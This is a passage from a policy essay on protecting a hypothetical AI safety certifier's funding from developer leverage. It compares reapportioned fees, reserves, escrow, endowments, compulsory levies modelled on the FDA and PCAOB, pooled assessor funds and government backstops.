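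A certifier can protect its income without savings by fixing the total it needs and dividing it among the remaining payers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with tobacco companies. According to FDA's *Tobacco User Fees*, fees from manufacturers and importers pay for its regulation of tobacco, and a statute sets the total for each year. FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* gives the total for the 2026 financial year as $712 million.

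eCFR's *User Fees* (2014) reproduces the rules for dividing the total. The FDA first splits it among six classes of product, based on how much of each class companies sold and the tax rates of 2003. Cigarettes carry 83.9% of the 2026 total and cigars 13.6%. Within a class, each company pays in proportion to its share of the tobacco taxes. The FDA recalculates these shares every quarter for most products and every year for cigars.

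If a company with a fifth of the cigarette market closed, the other companies' bills would soon rise by a quarter and the FDA would lose no revenue. If sales of every tobacco product halved, the FDA would still collect $712 million, and the fee on each cigarette would double.

The FDA has also reapportioned the shares of whole product classes. Before it started regulating cigars and pipe tobacco, it moved their shares to the other classes. According to FDA guidance, this would continue until the first full financial year after the new rule took effect. With the 2026 figures, leaving out cigars and pipe tobacco would raise the cigarette companies' part of the bill from 83.9% to 98.2%, or by about $102 million. If Meta stayed out of an AI scheme, the scheme's members would be in much the same position as those cigarette companies.

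The FDA can do this because tobacco companies have no easy way to avoid the bill. A company that disputes the amount must pay first and argue afterwards. If it doesn't pay, the law treats its products as "adulterated", which makes them illegal to sell.

Reapportionment protects the certifier's total budget but makes it more dependent on each remaining payer. The table shows the five-company example as payers leave one at a time, largest first. The last column applies the earlier test for when leniency pays, assuming that a strict decision makes the largest remaining payer 10 percentage points more likely to leave.

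| Payers left | Largest payer's bill | Largest share | Effective number of payers | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $60 million | 30% | 4.4 | 3% |
| 4 | $71 million | 36% | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| 3 | $89 million | 44% | 2.8 | 4.4% |
| 2 | $120 million | 60% | 1.9 | 6% |

The certifier has its full $200 million in every row, so its accounts would look healthy even as its largest payer's influence doubled. In a voluntary scheme, the rising bills could also drive out the remaining payers, as in the earlier unravelling example.

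A sensible compromise is to reapportion slowly and let the reserve cover the difference. Suppose the largest payer leaves and the certifier limits increases in the other four payers' bills to 10% a year. They would pay $154 million in the first year, $169 million in the second, $186 million in the third and the full $200 million in the fourth. The reserve would have to provide about $90 million in total, less than the $120 million needed to cover two years without reapportionment.

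### Escrow and longer commitments

A developer could pay its fees into escrow, an account that a neutral third party controls, a year or two before the certifier needs them. If the largest payer kept two years' fees there, or $120 million, the certifier would still receive $60 million a year for two years after that developer decided to leave. A refusal to pay would also lose most of its effect, because the money would already be in escrow.

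The deposit would cost a large developer little relative to its revenue. If the developer could earn six percentage points more on the money elsewhere, the deposit would cost it $7.2 million a year, about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. The burden would be much heavier for a start-up that has to borrow or sell shares to fund its deposit.

Escrow ties up more money than a shared reserve. Two years' deposits from all five developers would come to $400 million, compared with $120 million for a reserve that covers the departure of any one of them. Each deposit protects only against the departure of the developer that made it. But escrow is quick to set up, and the money belongs to the developers until the certifier earns it, so they may object less than they would to a 20% surcharge.

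An escrow account prevents a developer from using the money in it as leverage if the third party pays the certifier on fixed dates, but not if the developer has to approve each payment. The developer can also stop topping up the account, so the certifier would need to treat a missed deposit as notice that the developer is leaving and start looking for other money that day.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that frontier developers make multi-year funding commitments and promise access to their models, including those used only internally, in the same agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The main benefit is probably that a withdrawal would be visible. At present a developer can delay access without explanation. Under a five-year agreement covering funding and access, a delay would be a breach that the certifier could make public or take to arbitration.

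When the agreement expires, the developer can threaten to withdraw its money and its models at once, which is worse for the certifier than losing either alone. Staggering the agreements helps. If all five ended in the same year, the certifier would have to renegotiate its whole budget when the developers could share information with one another. If one ended each year, at most 30% of its income would be up for renewal at any time, and it could announce a strict decision about a developer that was committed to paying for four more years.

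Multi-year commitments also help in a slump if they specify dollar amounts rather than percentages of spending. But a developer short of cash will ask to renegotiate, and the certifier may prefer a smaller payment to a claim against a bankrupt company.

### An endowment

An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests permanently so that it can spend the returns. If the certifier spent 4% of the fund each year, it would need $5 billion to cover its whole $200 million budget. An endowment of $1.5 billion would replace the largest payer's $60 million.

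Five billion dollars is a huge sum for a regulator, but it is only about two and a half days of the capital investment that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. Once the companies had donated it, they couldn't threaten to stop paying, which makes a donation the strongest protection against exit, refusal and implicit threats.

One weakness of the endowment is that it may grow more slowly than the certifier's costs. If costs grew by 10% a year and the endowment by 3%, after seven years the certifier would need $390 million and the endowment would provide $246 million. The certifier would have to ask the same developers for the rest.

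The certifier should also take developers' donations in cash, or sell any donated shares immediately. A young AI company may prefer to give its own shares, since it has plenty of them and little cash. But if one developer's shares made up a fifth of the certifier's endowment, a decision to delay that developer's next model could cost the certifier tens of millions of dollars in an afternoon.

An endowment also removes a healthy pressure, because a certifier that nobody can defund may become slow or careless. Developers would have good reason to complain if a review that should take one month took four. Governments could address this through the certifier's board, but only if they were interested enough.

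### Caps and a wider base

As calculated earlier, five developers can't each stay within a 15% limit unless the certifier has other money. Daugirdas, the legal scholar whose cap Curl cites, also recommended requiring a minimum number of donors for each project. A cap reduces the harm when a developer leaves and makes threats to leave less frightening, but it doesn't raise any money by itself.

Caps also conflict with reapportionment. Suppose the certifier limits every payer to 30% of its budget. If one of its five payers leaves, the other four can still cover the full budget. If another leaves, the remaining three can provide at most 90%, and the certifier is $20 million short every year. It would need a rule, set in advance, for whether to break the cap or cut its budget. Without one, it would probably break the cap, because cutting the budget means laying people off.

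The most likely new payers in a wider funding base are cloud providers, which rent out the computers that run AI models, and large deployers, such as banks and hospital groups that use the models. Deployers are a natural choice because they rely on the certificate.

Suppose the five developers pay half of the $200 million in their usual proportions, five cloud providers pay $10 million each, and 200 deployers pay $250,000 each. The largest payer's share falls from 30% to 15%, and the effective number of payers rises from 4.4 to 14.5. These figures overstate the improvement, though, because Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, and others may be too. If the two largest developers in the example were also cloud providers, the largest payer's share would be 20% and the effective number 10.4, which is still a large improvement.

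The deployers would also steady the certifier's income in a slump. Adding more AI developers would help little, because they tend to do well or badly at the same time. If the $50 million from banks and hospitals held up while all other income fell by 35%, the certifier's total income would fall by 26%.

The hard part of widening the base is collecting the money. The certifier would have to find 200 companies in dozens of countries, agree on which of them use AI heavily enough to count, and persuade them to pay for something they can benefit from without paying. Few would volunteer, so a wider base probably needs a law that requires payment.

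### The accounting support fee

The United States has such a law for accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an annual "accounting support fee" pays for FASB's whole budget, as the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) explains. When the SEC reviewed the 2003 fee, FASB's parent foundation told it that neither the foundation nor FASB would accept contributions from the accounting profession. That was still their policy when the SEC reviewed the 2023 fee.

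A similar fee funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, listed companies generally pay if their shares in the United States were worth more than $75 million on average over the previous year, and stockbrokers pay part of the total. Under the statute reproduced by Justia, listed companies pay in proportion to their market value.

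The PCAOB has a very wide funding base. Over 8,500 companies were due to receive its cost details, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. Almost two-thirds of them would pay $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 would pay 87% of the total, an average of 0.087% each.

The PCAOB also gets most of its money from the auditors' clients, not from the auditors it inspects, so an audit firm that resents an inspection can't retaliate by withholding the support fee. The equivalent for AI would be to charge the companies that use frontier models instead of the developers the certifier judges.

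If 8,500 companies paid for the hypothetical certifier in the same proportions, the largest 1,000 would pay an average of $174,000 each and the other 7,500 about $3,500 each. Companies would be unlikely to leave a market over fees that size, and no single payer could put much pressure on the certifier's director by threatening to leave. A stock market crash would change each company's share of the bill but not the total.

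The fee works because the law makes it hard to refuse. FindLaw's *SEC Publishes Proposed PCAOB Rules For Funding* describes proposed rules under which failure to pay would violate the Securities Exchange Act. An international certifier would need many countries to pass similar laws. It would also need a measure of AI use that is as easy to look up as a company's market value, and none exists yet. A fee set as a percentage of each company's spending on AI services might work, with cloud providers collecting it as shops collect sales tax.

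A levy also replaces dependence on donors with dependence on whoever approves it. The SEC reviews FASB's fee every year and decides whether any other income would jeopardise the standard-setter's independence. This protects FASB from donors but makes the SEC's goodwill very important. An international certifier funded this way would depend on the governments that approved its levy each year.

### Keeping industry money away from standards and assessors

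Even if developers supply most of the money, the certifier can control what that money funds. Nguyen and colleagues want to separate three functions structurally and financially: defining what counts as safe and tested, building the shared testing tools, and evaluating the models. Only neutral money from outside the industry would fund the definitions. Industry would pay for the shared tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators could compare their results. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations, for example by pairing RAND's national security expertise with a civil rights group's expertise.

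Funding standards separately from developers' fees would be fairly cheap, because writing standards costs much less than testing. Suppose the certifier spends $20 million of its $200 million budget on standards. Governments or foundations could cover that directly, or a $500 million endowment could cover it at 4% a year. A developer that left or withheld its fee would then delay some testing, but it couldn't stop the certifier from updating its standards.

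It is less clear that developers' money does its harm through the standards. At Washington Mutual, examiners found hundreds of serious problems under the existing rules, but their superiors didn't act on them, and neutral funding for the rules wouldn't have changed that. The decision about what to do with a bad test result most needs protection. Nguyen and colleagues would give the evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public, which they think would achieve what careful choice of board members never has. But those institutions would need money too, and a non-profit that got most of its AI budget from three developers would have the same worries as a certifier.

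Industry money for shared tools carries a subtler risk, because evaluators can only find what their tools can measure. If developers paid generously for tests of hacking skill and little for tests of whether a model deceives its users, the evaluations would reflect those priorities even if nobody altered a result. To prevent this, a neutral body would have to choose which tools to build.

Koivula and Tlaie would separate developers from assessors by having a common fund choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set the qualifications for assessors. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. They also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period and to have a protected channel for reporting interference.

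The fund greatly reduces the danger that an assessor will go easy on its client. In the earlier example of an auditor that earned half its revenue from one developer, leniency was more profitable unless the chance of exposure was at least 10%. If the fund chose the assessors and a harsh report added only a 1% chance of losing the work, instead of 20%, that threshold would fall to 0.5%.

But the fund would still depend on a few developers. If it expected one of them to leave after a harsh report, it could give that developer's next model to a milder assessor, and outsiders would not know why. The fund could also shrink in a slump, since Koivula and Tlaie tie contributions to capital spending. Pooling therefore protects assessors well, but it protects the system as a whole rather poorly unless contributions are compulsory.

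Rotation also has drawbacks. An assessor that has worked with a developer for three years knows where its security is weak, while a new one has to find out. If only four organisations in the world can test a frontier model properly, each will soon have worked for every developer. A certifier that does its own testing could get much of the benefit of rotation by moving its staff between developers.

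### A backstop from governments

Under a state backstop, governments promise to cover a shortfall in the certifier's fee income, usually up to a limit. The promise costs them nothing in years without a shortfall, which makes it easier to obtain than regular dues. A backstop would cover both the loss of a payer and a slump, and could last longer than any realistic reserve.

WIPO is a good test of whether member states protect a fee-funded body from a slump, because it is an intergovernmental organization that gets most of its income from fees. Member states' dues provide 35 million of its 945 million Swiss francs of income for 2026/27, or less than 4%, and WIPO hasn't raised them in at least 25 years. If its fee income fell by 10%, member states would have to pay more than three and a half times their current dues to fill the gap. WIPO's rules don't commit them to doing so. If the reserves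 can't cover a deficit, the rules only require the members' assemblies to decide what to do about it (WIPO 2015).

A useful backstop would have to be more specific. The treaty could require members to pay fixed shares within 60 days whenever fee income fell more than 10% below budget. Like the release of the reserve, payment should be automatic, because a vote would give the governments that host the developers a chance to bargain over the certifier's decisions.

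How states divide the cost of the backstop matters as much as what triggers it. Suppose the backstop covers up to $70 million a year, enough for a 35% fall in income. If states divided the cost according to where developers are based, the United States would owe 75%, or $52.5 million, in the earlier example with three American developers. If the US government had encouraged those companies to stop paying, it would probably not pay in their place, leaving $17.5 million when the certifier needed the backstop most. If states divided the cost according to where developers earn their revenue, the United States would owe 40%, and $42 million would remain if it didn't pay.

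A guarantee might also encourage developers to withhold their fees, knowing that the certifier would survive. Making the guarantee a loan could discourage this. If states advanced $70 million a year for two years, the certifier could repay them $28 million a year for five years, which would add 14% to the developers' fees. Developers in a compulsory scheme would then gain nothing as a group by refusing to pay. In a voluntary scheme, the repayments would give developers another reason to leave.

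If the certifier also relied on governments for regular money, it would face the same implicit threats from them. Curl reports that some observers thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare the coronavirus a global emergency because it feared upsetting China and losing China's voluntary contributions. This is a suspicion, and officials had other reasons to hesitate over a new disease. Still, the WHO relied mostly on voluntary contributions, and a director in that position would have to consider how donors might react.

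Curl expects the problem to be worse for an AI body, because almost any decision that affects the balance of power between the United States and China will annoy one of them. He would cap each member's compulsory dues, and he suggests separating votes from payments, as CERN does by giving each member one vote. These rules protect the certifier from large states in the same way that a cap on fees protects it from large developers, and they have the same weakness, because other members have to make up the money that the largest one doesn't pay.

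### Which protection meets which danger

The protections work best in combination, because most of them don't address at least one of the dangers. The ratings in the table are judgements, and the dollar amounts are for the hypothetical certifier.

| Protection | A payer leaves | A payer refuses to pay | Implicit threats | Slump | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reserve | Good for about two years | Good for about two years | Some help | Good for about two years | $218 million, saved over years |
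| Reapportionment | Good if the certificate is compulsory | Good, but the other payers cover the debt | Makes them worse | Good if the certificate is compulsory | Higher bills and more concentrated income |
| Escrow | Two years' warning | Good | Some help | Some help | $400 million of developers' money tied up |
| Multi-year funding tied to model access | Good until it expires | Some help | Good until it expires | Some help | Money and access can end together |
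| Endowment | Very good | Very good | Very good | Depends on the investments | $5 billion at the start |
| Cap on each payer's share | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Some help | None | Needs money from elsewhere |
| Wider base of payers | Good | Good | Good | Some help | Hard to collect without new laws |
| Compulsory levy on AI users | Very good | Good | Good | Good if the total is fixed | Laws in many countries |
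| Non-industry money for standards | Protects the standards only | Protects the standards only | Protects the standards only | Protects the standards only | About $20 million a year of public or charitable money |
| Pooled fund that chooses assessors | None | None | Good for assessors, little for the fund | None | Fewer long relationships between assessors and developers |
| State backstop | Good if the shares are spread out | Good unless a large state backs the refusal | Some help, but adds pressure from states | Good | Governments must accept an open-ended risk |
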